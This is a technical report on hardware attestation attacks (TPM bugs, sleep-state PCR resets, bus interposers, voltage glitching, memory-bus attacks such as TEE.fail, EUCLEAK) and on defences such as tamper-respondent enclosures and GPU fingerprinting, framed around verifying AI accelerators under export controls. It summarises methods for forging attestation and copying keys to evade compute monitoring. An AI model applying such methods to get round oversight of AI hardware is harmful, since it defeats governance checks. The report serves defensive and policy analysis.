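The security company Quarkslab found two such mistakes, which became public in 2023. CVE-2023-1017 lets a malicious command write two bytes past the end of a memory buffer, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-1017* (2023). CVE-2023-1018 lets a command read past the end of the buffer. Quarkslab's *Two major vulnerabilities found in the TPM2.0* reports that the flaws affected every virtualisation product the company tested, as well as hardware TPMs. To exploit them, an attacker needs only an ordinary program that can send commands to the TPM.

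Changing two bytes of memory can be enough to alter how a program runs. According to Security Affairs' *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 flaws could impact billions of devices*, CERT/CC warned that an attacker might read sensitive data, crash the TPM or run their own code inside it. The rest of the computer might not detect that code. Whether an attacker can do any of this depends on how each maker arranged the TPM's memory. Unlike the research on ROCA and TPM-Fail, the published warnings don't include an estimate of the cost or time needed to extract a key.

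The reference code had another error of this kind in 2025, CVE-2025-2884, in a function that signs data with a keyed hash. The function didn't check that the requested signature scheme suited the key, so inconsistent parameters could make it read beyond the intended memory. Trusted Computing Group's *VRT0009 Advisory* says that ordinary programs can trigger the error. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-2884* (2025) gives it a severity of 6.6 out of 10, with a high risk to data confidentiality but none to integrity. Intruder's *CVE-2025-2884* (2025) lists a score of 9.8, which assumes an attack over a network. The lower score fits the advisory better, though a server that passes outsiders' commands to its TPM would be at greater risk.

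After the Trusted Computing Group corrected its code, the makers of TPMs and computers still had to produce their own updates. Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025) lists Windows 11 updates from October 2025, four months after the flaw became public. Debian's *CVE-2025-2884* points to a separate entry for libtpms, a software TPM library that has the same bug. In August 2026, CIRCL's *CVE-2025-2884 (GCVE-0-2025-2884)* (2025) still recorded no exploitation.

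A regulator might buy TPMs from three makers so that one flaw can't compromise the whole fleet. That works only if the makers wrote the vulnerable code independently. Caliptra poses a similar risk for accelerators, because a mistake its reviewers missed could affect competing products at the same time.

Unlike most owners, the owner in Gdansk may prefer to leave a security flaw unpatched, so the verifier should set a deadline after which it rejects old firmware. But a new version number isn't enough if an attacker could already have run code inside the TPM, because the seeds may have leaked before the update.

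### A genuine signature on false measurements

An attacker can sometimes deceive the verifier without learning any secret. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates such an attack, which exploits how computers go to sleep.

Putting a computer to sleep cuts power to its TPM, which would normally erase the PCRs. The operating system is supposed to have the TPM save its state first, and the motherboard's firmware has the TPM restore it when the computer wakes. Han and colleagues took control of the operating system and skipped this save. On vulnerable computers, the PCRs then returned to their starting values while the attacker's software stayed in memory. That software could extend the PCRs with the hashes of an approved boot, which it had taken from the event log. The TPM would then sign a genuine quote describing software the computer wasn't running.

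The attack needs administrator control of the operating system but no physical access. It worked because the TPM 2.0 standard left the motherboard's firmware to take "corrective action" when there was no saved state, but didn't specify the action. In the same situation, a TPM that follows the older 1.2 standard stops working until the next full restart. The attack could reset the PCRs on all six TPM 2.0 computers tested and on none of the five with TPM 1.2. One model was vulnerable with a TPM 2.0 and safe with a TPM 1.2, with the same motherboard firmware. On one of the six, the attack couldn't reproduce the right PCR values because the firmware had logged hashes that it never put into the PCRs.

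A second flaw affected the dynamic root of trust for measurement. The program tboot, which many Linux systems use with Intel's version, didn't measure some of the memory addresses that determined which code it ran next. By changing those addresses, the researchers could forge the dynamic PCRs with either version of the TPM. They wrote a fix for tboot, but the sleep flaw was harder to fix because each motherboard maker had to release new firmware. A follow-up paper, *BitLeaker* (Han, 2019), reported that the sleep flaw affected firmware TPMs as well as discrete ones.

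Data-centre servers rarely need to sleep, so an operator can turn the sleep function off, but a distant verifier can't easily confirm this. If the motherboard in Gdansk has the flaw, the owner can forge the PCRs that cover the firmware and its settings, so a quote that lists the corrected firmware doesn't show that the owner installed it. The TPM's reset count should rise during the attack, but an ordinary restart would also raise it. An inspector could test the server directly with *Napper*, a tool for detecting the sleep flaw.

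Accelerator designers have to prevent the same attack. If the chip enters a low-power state or resets one of its security processors, it should either keep its old measurements or take new ones before it signs another report.

### Copied keys and misused keys

ROCA and TPM-Fail give the attacker a copy of the key. The sleep attack makes the TPM sign something false without revealing the key. Chromium drew the same distinction for a flaw that let attackers reset a TPM separately from its computer. The flaw compromised the TPM's operating state, but not its stored secrets.

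| | Copied key | Misused key |
|---|---|---|
| Where false answers can come from | Any computer | Only the original device |
| Effect of a firmware fix | Stops new leaks, but the copy still works | Stops the false reports once installed |
| Can the device keep its key? | No | Usually |
| Can a timed challenge still locate the device? | No | Yes, if only the device can answer in time |

An owner who can make accelerator A misreport its firmware but cannot copy its key must still keep the accelerator close to the landmark. A regulator looking for smuggled chips might therefore tolerate the flaw for a few weeks while the manufacturer prepares a fix. Under a treaty that limits what the chip may run, however, false reports are just as damaging as a copied key.

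If the reference-code flaws let an attacker run code inside a TPM, the attacker might only forge quotes, or might read out the TPM's seeds and recreate every key that depends on them. An investigator who later finds a false report may not be able to tell which happened, so the registrar should treat the keys as copied and replace them.

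## Attacks by someone who holds the hardware

Besides sending commands to chips, the owner in Gdansk can open the server, attach wires to the motherboard, disturb a chip's power supply or send the chip to a laboratory. Researchers have demonstrated all of these attacks on TPMs or on the processors around them, in one case with less than $200 of equipment.

The cost per chip matters more than the price of the tools, because the owner can reuse the tools but has to extract each chip's key separately. If extracting a key took a technician three hours at $100 an hour, it would add $300, or 1%, to the cost of a $30,000 accelerator. If it took 40 hours in a laboratory that charged $500 an hour, it would add $20,000. If the work also ruined one chip in five, the lost chips would add another $7,500 per surviving chip.

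### The wires between the TPM and the processor

A discrete TPM exchanges messages with the processor over exposed wires on the motherboard, and anyone who attaches a recorder to those wires can read the messages. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) reports that Winter and Dietrich had already done this with fairly inexpensive equipment.

Attackers who record the signals on a TPM's wires are usually after a disk encryption key. By default, Microsoft's BitLocker has the TPM unseal this key at every start and send it over the wires unencrypted, so a thief who records a single start can decrypt the disk. But the recording doesn't contain the TPM's seeds or the private halves of its endorsement key and attestation keys, because the TPM never sends those unencrypted. The recording does contain the TPM's quotes, but the owner in Gdansk sends those to the verifier anyway.

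Altering the traffic would help the owner more. An interposer, a small circuit inserted into a connection, can block messages, change them or add its own. An attacker may also be able to reset the TPM separately from the computer, as Bernhard Kauer showed in 2007. As in the sleep attack, the result is a genuine quote about software that the server isn't running, but the owner doesn't need a flaw in the motherboard's firmware. The owner could also move the TPM to a board of their own and send it any measurements they liked.

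TPM 2.0 offers encrypted sessions as a defence. The host picks a random secret and encrypts it with one of the TPM's public keys, and both sides derive session keys from the secret. They then encrypt the sensitive part of each message and add a keyed hash, so someone recording the traffic can't read that part and the receiver rejects altered messages. The host has to know the TPM's real public key beforehand, or a device placed between them (an interposer) could substitute its own.

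Encrypted sessions would stop a laptop thief from reading the disk key. They don't stop an attacker from resetting the TPM separately from the host, and they hide nothing from an owner who controls the host, because the host is one end of the session.

Jacob and colleagues consider a firmware TPM safer than a discrete one for a disk key with no PIN, because recording the signals on a discrete TPM's wires is easier than their own attack on the processor. They recommend a discrete TPM for private keys that should never leave the TPM, and an attestation key is one of these.

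### Restoring a firmware TPM's old state

A firmware TPM has no exposed wires for its commands, but it usually keeps its lasting data in a flash chip on the motherboard. The data is encrypted, so the owner can't read or edit it, but they can save a copy and put it back later. To prevent this, many computers use a flash chip with counters that can only go up, which lets the processor recognise old data.

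In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) used a cheap interposer to bypass these counters on two laptops. On an AMD-based HP laptop, the processor never checked that the flash chip had raised its counter. On an Intel-based Framework laptop, disturbing the power supply of the Winbond flash chip made it leak the key that authenticates its counter values. Two AMD desktops had no such counters, so writing an old copy back to the flash chip was enough. Every Intel system tested rejected this simple restore.

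The researchers used the attack to guess PINs. Restoring the old data also restored the TPM's count of failed attempts, so the lockout never took effect. The worst-case time to find a PIN fell from 69 days to 40 hours for a four-digit Windows PIN, and from 19 years to 20 days for a six-digit BitLocker PIN. Microsoft agreed to raise its recommended minimum for Windows PINs to six digits. AMD acknowledged the report without committing to a fix, and Winbond is considering a change to its chips.

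The owner in Gdansk already knows the PINs, but could use the same method to roll back the TPM's monotonic counters. Suppose accelerator A's usage log ends at entry 55 and the counter is also at 55. The owner restores a copy of the flash data from when both were at 40, together with the matching log, and the last 15 entries disappear. The TPM's reset count would probably go back too, which could hide restarts. Werling and colleagues didn't test either attack, but a firmware TPM has to keep these numbers in storage that survives a power cut, which on the affected machines is the flash chip.

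This attack reveals none of the TPM's keys. The attack also shows that protected counters can make repairs harder. When the Framework laptop's flash chip failed, the processor rejected a replacement, and Framework offered only a new motherboard. Replacing the motherboard in a registered server would probably also require enrolling a new TPM.

### Making a security processor skip a check

Fault injection means disturbing a chip at a chosen moment to cause an error. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues briefly lowered the voltage of AMD's secure processor, a small security core inside AMD's main processors, while it was checking its firmware. The secure processor then accepted the researchers' own signing key and ran their firmware.

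*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how this compromised attestation. AMD derives the key that signs reports about protected virtual machines from a secret seed, so that newer firmware can calculate the keys for older versions but not the reverse. The researchers' firmware declared the highest possible version number, so the core gave it a seed from which they could calculate the key for every version. With that seed, an attacker can sign reports about virtual machines that don't exist. The attack worked on three generations of processors, Zen 1 to Zen 3.

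The same security core runs AMD's firmware TPM. In faulTPM, Jacob and colleagues adapted the glitch to a laptop and two desktop configurations with Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. The equipment cost about $195, including $120 for test probes. With practice, they could complete the attack on a new machine in two to three hours.

The glitch gave the researchers a secret unique to that processor, which decrypts the TPM's data in the flash chip. They could then repeat the extraction from a new copy of the flash data in about 15 minutes, without another glitch. They recovered the TPM's complete internal state, so PCR policies and limits on password guesses no longer protected its secrets. They used this to decrypt a BitLocker disk, not to forge quotes, but somebody with that state should be able to run a copy of the TPM on another computer.

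AMD can't repair these processors with an update, since new firmware would have to rely on secrets that the attacker can also reach. Jacob and colleagues expected no fix before the next generation of processors. They note that Intel has added circuits that detect such disturbances to its equivalent security core.

In 2026, Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan, a Zen 3 server processor, without the glitch. They used only software, but needed administrator access and the ability to rewrite the motherboard's firmware. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but not from programming them, and the ability to program them was enough to work out the seed. One of the two methods overwrites the original seed, so that only the attacker's copy can then be used to attest as that chip, but this would be little obstacle to a smuggler who planned to use the copy.

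AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That isn't convincing because nobody can patch the flaw, which is in permanent boot code. AMD had contained it by giving newer firmware versions different keys, but an attacker with the root seed can calculate those keys too.

### Reading encrypted memory

A trusted execution environment encrypts its data before sending it to the server's memory modules. In 2025, two groups of researchers still extracted secrets by placing interposers between the modules and the motherboard.

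They exploited the way the encryption works. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from such attacks, current server processors always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, as long as the key stays the same. Suppose a program stores a digit from 0 to 3 at one address, and the attacker has seen it store each digit once:

| Digit stored | Ciphertext on the wires |
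|---|---|
| 0 | 91 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 58 |
| 3 | 40 |

If 58 appears again at that address, the attacker knows the digit is 2 without breaking the cipher. Intel's older SGX protection for PCs prevented this by varying the encryption with every write. Intel gave that up on servers to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

WireTap, the first of the three attacks, recorded traffic to DDR4 memory, the older of the two types now common in servers. The researchers built the interposer from second-hand electronics and extracted a server's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, as SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports.

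Battering RAM also targets DDR4 memory, but it redirects traffic as well as reading it. Its interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities involved. BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the server starts and begins redirecting addresses later. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack compromises Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines.

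TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5 memory and therefore to much newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *Poster* that hobbyists could build the equipment for under $1,000, although earlier work had put a comparable set-up at about $170,000. Reports differ on how long the attack takes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives about 15 minutes, while Schneier (2025) gives three minutes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, but the owner in Gdansk already does.

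### From one signature to forged reports

TEE.fail led to forged reports because Intel's attestation depends on a single key in each processor, which Intel certifies.

1. A protected program uses this key to vouch for a second key, which signs the reports about virtual machines.
2. To make an ECDSA signature, the program looks up values in a table according to successive pieces of *k*, the secret random number. The researchers recognised the encrypted table entries as the program read them and recovered *k* from a single signature.
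3. Anyone who knows *k* for one signature can calculate the private key with the same formula as in TPM-Fail.
4. With that private key, the researchers certified a signing key of their own and could sign any report they liked, on any computer.

A forged report with nonsensical measurements still passed at "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level. The processor's firmware was up to date, so a verifier that checked for missing updates would not have detected the forgery.

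AMD's newest server processors hide the ciphertext of protected virtual machines from the host's software. An interposer on the memory bus can still read it, and Chuang and colleagues used one to extract signing keys from a program inside such a virtual machine.

### What TEE.fail did to GPU attestation

The researchers also defeated NVIDIA's confidential computing without extracting a key from a GPU. NVIDIA's design relies on a protected virtual machine to request the GPU's report and set up an encrypted link with the GPU. With Intel's key, an attacker can pass off an ordinary program as that virtual machine.

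Chuang and colleagues obtained an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. They did this with dstack, a set of software tools for running applications in protected virtual machines. Two applications, a programming notebook host and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. This was another cuckoo attack, because the GPU that produced the real signature wasn't in the computer doing the work.

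For a customer who sends private data, a forged processor report is as bad as a stolen GPU key. A verifier that wants to locate accelerator A is less exposed if it knows A's identity key and times A's own answer, because a forged processor report doesn't make a distant chip answer sooner. But some designs rely on host software to check that the GPU is in the next slot, and if the evidence for that software comes from the processor's attestation, the owner could forge that evidence.

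A discrete host TPM keeps its keys out of main memory, so these interposers can't read them there. They may still make the TPM's quotes unreliable, since an owner who can corrupt memory might change approved software after it is measured.

### Listening to a certified chip

Chips give off weak electromagnetic signals as they compute. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab used these signals to extract an ECDSA private key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a login token with an Infineon security chip. The time Infineon's cryptographic library took for one step involving *k*, the secret number ECDSA uses once per signature, varied, and a probe held close to the chip picked up the variation.

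The equipment cost about 11,000 euros. Roche needed the token for only a few minutes to take the measurements, and the calculation then took up to a day. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels, even though evaluators check for side channels.

Roche found the same flaw in Infineon's TPMs. The attack recovers signing keys, so it threatens a TPM's elliptic-curve attestation keys. The endorsement key is less exposed because it normally only decrypts. However, an attacker who copies an attestation key can still forge quotes to the verifier in Gdansk until the registrar replaces that key. RSA attestation keys would avoid this flaw.

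Infineon wrote a corrected version of its library. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already switched new tokens to its own library but couldn't update the older ones. TPM firmware can usually be updated, but as with ROCA, an update can't protect a key that somebody has already copied.

The equipment would cost only 11 euros per chip if spread over 1,000 chips. The skilled work on each chip would slow the owner down, but a team that repeats it a thousand times will get faster.

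### Opening the chip

In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, who reverse-engineers chips, reported that he had extracted secrets from an Infineon security chip used as a TPM. He opened the package, got past the protective mesh of wires and tapped the unencrypted data inside. The attack took him about six months to develop. Infineon replied that it had known such attacks were possible but that the skill required made them unlikely to affect many users.

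That was a reasonable answer for office PCs, but a state that wanted to hide thousands of accelerators could hire people with the skill. Most of the six months went on working out a method, which those people could reuse. Jacob and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no full compromise of a discrete TPM's state. This is hard to reconcile with Tarnovsky's result, unless they meant only attacks that others could repeat from a published description.

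Laboratories now have better tools, such as focused ion beams, which can cut and reconnect wires inside a chip, and laser scanning microscopes, which can reveal what a circuit is storing while the chip runs. In 2021, Krachenfels and colleagues recorded laser measurements from chips whose keys they knew, trained software on the measurements, and used it to read unknown keys from other chips of the same model, all without knowing the chips' layout. This method suits an owner with a large fleet, who can train the software on a few chips and then use it to read keys from the rest.

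### The key inside the accelerator

None of these attacks extracted the identity key of a data-centre GPU. Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access could "potentially" extract it with an ion beam or a laser microscope, but the experiments they cite were on other kinds of chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists known attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, including electromagnetic side channels, cache side channels and code injection, but none of them recovered the identity key.

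A GPU's packaging makes invasive attacks difficult. Modern GPUs have several dense layers, with memory in the same package, and an attacker who opens one is likely to ruin it. Tarnovsky could afford to destroy cheap chips while he learned. Someone practising on accelerators would need a much larger budget, though faulty ones might be good enough for some of the practice.

Fault injection seems a more immediate concern because it can work without opening the chip's package. Like AMD's processors, NVIDIA's GPUs have small security cores that check firmware and use a secret from fuses. In 2021, Bittner and colleagues used voltage glitches to defeat the boot security of NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip for cars and other embedded systems, and extracted keys for decrypting its firmware. The Tegra X2 is older than the Hopper GPUs and has a different design, so the result doesn't show that Hopper GPUs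 are vulnerable, but it makes the absence of a published attack on them less reassuring. NVIDIA may have added good defences since then, or researchers may not have spent enough time and money on $30,000 chips, and a state that succeeded would have no reason to publish its attack.

### "Out of scope"

The processor makers don't dispute that the memory attacks work. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that it had described these limits in 2021 and did not plan to list the attacks in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. It also said that an optional integrity check on some newer processors can help against attacks that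 redirect memory accesses, such as Battering RAM. Changing the encryption would require new hardware.

This is a fair answer for ordinary cloud computing. The customer wants protection from the cloud company's software and from staff who log in remotely, and can usually rely on the company to guard the building. *TEE Anchor* similarly notes that an interposer has to be installed in the machine itself, so servers in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack. Most customers might also prefer a terabyte of protected memory to a much smaller amount with stronger encryption.

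Processor makers assumed that the operator would keep attackers away from the hardware. That assumption fails when the operator might be the attacker. Chuang and colleagues found this problem in blockchain networks that let any computer join, wherever it is, if it presents a valid attestation. These networks use attestation so that they don't have to trust the operator.

A verifier of export controls or treaties could easily make the same mistake. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) suggests building AI verification on commercial trusted execution environments, because companies already have financial reasons to improve them. That would save a lot of time and money, but most of the companies' customers don't need protection from a hostile owner who physically tampers with the hardware, so companies may never have a financial reason to provide it.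 Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that the hardware is hard to audit.

Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to find out how well the platform is physically protected. It suggests that owners use processors' certificates to identify which ones they control. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects now similarly accept only listed processors in places known to be secure. This works if the people running those places are trustworthy. In Gdansk, the verifier would learn from the certificate that the processor belongs to the owner it already suspects.

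The makers' reply accurately describes what they sell, but verifiers should take it as a warning that a valid signature from such a processor is weak evidence when the owner can open the server. An attack that needs physical access can also later become possible with software alone. Extracting AMD's seeds took a voltage glitch in 2021, but only software on EPYC Milan in 2026.

Makers of discrete TPMs promise more protection, and their Common Criteria evaluations cover attackers who have physical possession of the chip. Published attacks on the chips themselves have also needed much more expensive equipment than attacks on firmware TPMs. These are good reasons to prefer a discrete TPM for the host's keys, but they don't make accelerator A's own key any safer, because that key is in the GPU.

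### The attacks compared

In rough order of equipment cost, the demonstrated attacks compare as follows.

| Attack and target | Equipment | Time | What the attacker gets | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Qin (2026), AMD EPYC Milan | None beyond the server | Up to 256 restarts with one method | Root seed of the attestation key | AMD: no action needed |
| Bus recording, discrete TPM | Inexpensive recorder | One start of the machine | Unsealed data, but not the TPM's private keys | Microsoft: add a PIN |
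| *Hello Again* (2026), firmware TPMs | Cheap interposer or flash programmer | 40 hours at most for a four-digit PIN | Old TPM state and unlimited PIN guesses | Microsoft: longer PINs; no committed fix from AMD or Winbond |
| Battering RAM (2025), Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Under €50 | Not reported | Protected memory, including attestation keys on Intel | Out of scope; optional integrity check on some newer Intel chips |
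| *One Glitch* (2021), AMD Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Similar to faulTPM | Similar to faulTPM | Seeds of attestation keys | Needs new hardware |
| faulTPM (2023), AMD firmware TPM | Under $200 | 2–3 hours, then 15 minutes per repeat | Complete TPM state | Needs new hardware |
| WireTap (2025), Intel servers with DDR4 | About $1,000 | 45 minutes | SGX attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025), Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | 3 or 15 minutes, depending on the report | Intel attestation key; signing keys from AMD virtual machines | Out of scope |
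| EUCLEAK (2024), Infineon security chips | About €11,000 | Minutes of access, then up to a day | ECDSA private key | Corrected library |
| Tarnovsky (2010), Infineon TPM | Specialist laboratory | About six months to develop | Secrets inside the chip | Infineon: too difficult to affect many users |

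## Making a stolen key harder to get and easier to detect

Most of the hardware attacks begin with someone opening a case to attach wires, fit an interposer or take a chip to a laboratory. An enclosure can be designed to destroy the key when someone opens it. If the owner in Gdansk still gets a copy of the key, the verifier needs another way to detect that accelerator A is gone.

### Enclosures that erase the key

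Banks keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, small computers built to resist physical attack. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, describe how IBM protects one such device. A flexible plastic envelope surrounds the circuit board, and hard, opaque resin covers the envelope. Conductive tracks zigzag through the plastic in four layers, with gaps of at most 0.3 mm on the most sensitive one. The protection works in three steps:

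1. A battery-powered circuit measures the tracks' resistance all the time.
2. If somebody drills or cuts the envelope, a track breaks and the resistance changes.
3. The circuit erases the keys, which it holds in memory that needs constant power.

O'Gara and colleagues call this kind of enclosure tamper-respondent because it responds to an intrusion instead of only leaving a mark for an inspector to find. They also describe versions that fill the case with radio waves and detect changes in the reflections. Besides erasing a key, the response can include blowing fuses that disable the accelerator.

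Accelerator A's identity key comes from its fuses, which nobody can erase. A mesh could disable the chip, but an attacker with a good laboratory might still read its fuses afterward. A future accelerator could avoid this by encrypting its identity key with a second key stored only in the enclosure's erasable memory.

### Keys that come from the enclosure

A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives a value from small manufacturing differences that even the maker can't reproduce. The most common type uses SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. When the chip powers on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way every time. The chip computes a key from this pattern and loses the key when it powers off, so an attacker who opens an unpowered chip finds no stored key.

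An SRAM PUF doesn't protect the rest of the chip. An attacker can still probe the internal wires that carry the key when the chip uses it. The PUF also doesn't detect a hole drilled elsewhere in the package, because its memory cells still settle in the same pattern.

Immler and colleagues therefore derived the key from the enclosure. Their cover is a flexible circuit board containing a fine mesh of electrodes. A circuit underneath measures differences in capacitance (how much charge the electrodes hold between them) at 128 points. It sorts each reading into one of 40 intervals, each about 500 units wide, and computes the key from the interval numbers. Here is a simplified example with three points.

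| Point | At the factory | Later, cover intact | After drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,230 (interval 2) | 1,290 (interval 2) | 4,100 (interval 8) |
| 2 | 3,780 (interval 7) | 3,720 (interval 7) | 3,740 (interval 7) |
| 3 | 2,260 (interval 4) | 2,300 (interval 4) | 890 (interval 1) |

The intact cover always gives 2, 7, 4 and therefore the same key. The drilled cover gives 8, 7, 1, which produces a useless key. Stored data corrects the few readings that drift across a boundary.

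The researchers made 115 covers and attacked several of them. A single 0.3 mm hole changed at least 23 of the 128 readings. Each reading contributes about 3.46 bits of unpredictability, so an attacker who knew all the unchanged readings would still face about 2⁸⁰ possibilities. Repairing the cover reduced that number. After the researchers drilled a 5 mm hole and reconnected the electrodes with thin copper wire, 18 readings were wrong, which left about 2⁶² possibilities. After they repaired a 0.3 mm hole, only eight were wrong, which left about 2²⁸ possibilities, few enough for a laptop to search quickly.

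A separate measurement of total capacitance would still have exposed both repairs at the next startup. The researchers had also made the larger repair easier by reconnecting some electrodes before they fitted the cover. But they lacked the tools to try patching one cover with a piece of another, and they were aiming for roughly FIPS 140-2 Level 3, which is well below the protection needed to resist a state.

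A future accelerator could compute its identity key as KDF(*U* ‖ *P*), where *U* is the fused secret and *P* comes from the enclosure. An attacker who read the fuses would then still need *P*. An enclosure could also help bind accelerator A to the host TPM. If it surrounded both, the verifier could ask it to sign each challenge with its own key. Opening the case to remove the accelerator would destroy that key, and the verifier would detect the intrusion from the missing signature even if the owner blocked an alarm.

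### Heat, repair and shipping

Nobody has shown that these enclosures work around a data-centre accelerator. The IBM module that Immler and colleagues describe is rated only for 10 to 35 °C. Their own cover worked from −20 to +60 °C, but without a GPU heating it from inside. A modern accelerator can give off 700 watts or more, and all of that heat has to leave the enclosure. A mesh between the chip and its cooler would need to conduct heat extremely well. A larger enclosure could contain the cooler too, but pipes or air would then have to pass through the wall, and each opening could let a probe in.

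Repairs are harder still, because the cover is designed to stop even its owner from servicing what is inside. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, a sealed case with eight has a 34% chance of at least one failure in a year (1 − 0.95⁸), and a sealed rack with 72 has a 98% chance. Spare accelerators inside the case would postpone repairs. Once the spares run out, somebody the verifier trusts has to open the case, supervise the repair and register a new enclosure key.

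O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a large cluster. If each enclosure gave one false alarm a century, 100,000 enclosures would give 1,000 a year, or almost three a day. Permanently disabling a $30,000 chip each time would cost $30 million a year. Erasing a replaceable key would cost much less, but an inspector would have to visit after each alarm.

An enclosure with a battery also has to stay switched on from the factory to the data centre. According to Immler and colleagues, makers usually send such devices by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat, cold or vibration could set off the alarm. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping accelerators powered during shipment, much as shippers keep some goods refrigerated. A PUF cover needs no power in transit. If somebody drills into it in a warehouse, the device fails to recover its key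 when it first starts at the data centre.

### FlexHEG and the first prototypes

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put such an enclosure around both the AI chip and the dedicated processor that Aarne and Petrie propose. That processor would check whether the chip's use follows set rules and sign the results. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* already set resistance to tampering by states as a goal. FlexHEG would still need a signing key, but the key would sit in a small processor that outsiders could audit, inside an enclosure designed to resist a hostile owner.

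*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, finds that FlexHEG still needs research and development. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect that early versions may compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years.

The prototypes so far cover only parts of the system. Posting on a forum as jonathan h, the founder of TamperSec, a company developing enclosures for AI hardware, advertised for engineers to design and prototype its tamper-detection layers. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes tests of a tamper response that physically destroys the GPU. The results were mixed, and the approach faces serious safety and shipping problems.

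### Recognising a GPU without a stored key

Tee and Happel, who works at TamperSec, propose identifying a GPU by its behavior, so there is no key to copy. Their test uses the many small processors that run in parallel inside a GPU. One thread of work on each processor races to add 1 to a shared counter and records the number it found there, which gives its place in the order. Manufacturing differences affect this order. The verifier sends a seed, a number that determines which threads take part and how long each waits, so each seed gives a different fingerprint.

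The verifier compares two fingerprints by adding up the absolute differences between their entries. Suppose accelerator A's registered fingerprint is 4, 1, 3, 2 and accelerator B's is 1, 3, 2, 4. A new answer of 4, 2, 3, 1 differs from A's by 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and from B's by 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8, so it probably came from A.

Tee and Happel rented 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs and ran the test on each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the register and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. They identified the right GPU from a single run 98.8% of the time, and from the better match in a pair of runs 100% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. In a further test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

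These are good results for software that needs no new hardware, but it is hard to combine with a location check because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If the run time varies by 1%, or 29 ms, the verifier can't tell that variation from travel time, and the distance estimate shifts by 200 × 29 / 2 = 2,900 km in fibre. To detect the extra 1.25 ms for a round trip between Gdansk and Kaliningrad, the verifier would need to know the run time to within about 0.04%. An owner who overclocked the GPU and finished 5% sooner would gain 145 ms, enough to hide the GPU 14,500 km away.

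Without a tight time limit, the fingerprint shows only that the owner still has access to accelerator A somewhere. The owner could run the test on A in Kaliningrad and forward the result.

Tee and Happel say the test needs trials on more GPUs and seeds. Even if the single-run error rate stayed at 1.2% in a fleet of 100,000, about 1,200 chips would wrongly fail each round. It's also unclear whether fingerprints survive shipping, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. The test is secure only if the owner can't simulate the GPU or speed up the test, and nobody has established that. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different tests, so that a new one could still catch an owner who defeats the known ones.

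To register each GPU, the manufacturer would also have to run the test on it for almost 12 hours before selling it. Each seed is safe to use only once, so daily checks for five years need about 1,826 seeds, and each seed takes eight runs. The verifier would then have to keep the results secret, since an owner who stole them could answer the checks without the chip.

### Signs that somebody has copied a key

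Suppose a landmark in Gdansk gets an answer signed with accelerator A's key after 0.5 ms, which puts the responding device within 75 km. A minute later, a landmark in Singapore gets an answer signed with the same key after 2 ms, which puts the responding device within 300 km. The two cities are more than 9,000 km apart, so at least two devices have the key. This might happen if a smuggler's customer tried to register accelerator A, or used the manufacturer's attestation service.

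Counters can reveal a copied key without timing measurements. If each report includes a number that rises by 1 with every signature, and the owner copies the key at 502, the verifier may receive two different reports numbered 503. An inspector could also compare the operating hours listed in the reports with those on the accelerator. If the reports from Gdansk listed 4,000 hours but accelerator A itself showed 6,100, something else must have signed the reports.

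The register can also reveal a copied key if the key is used for attestation after the owner has reported its chip scrapped. Low power use may be another sign of copied keys, because 1,000 busy accelerators at 700 watts each should draw at least 700 kilowatts.

The verifier can also ask 50 registered accelerators to do a heavy calculation at the same moment. One ordinary server with 50 copied keys could sign all the answers, but it couldn't do the work of 50 GPUs.

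| Check | What it can catch | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One key in two places | The original and a copy both answering, or several copies | Only one device ever answers |
| Signature counter | Two devices signing without coordination | The copy alone continues the count, or the devices share one |
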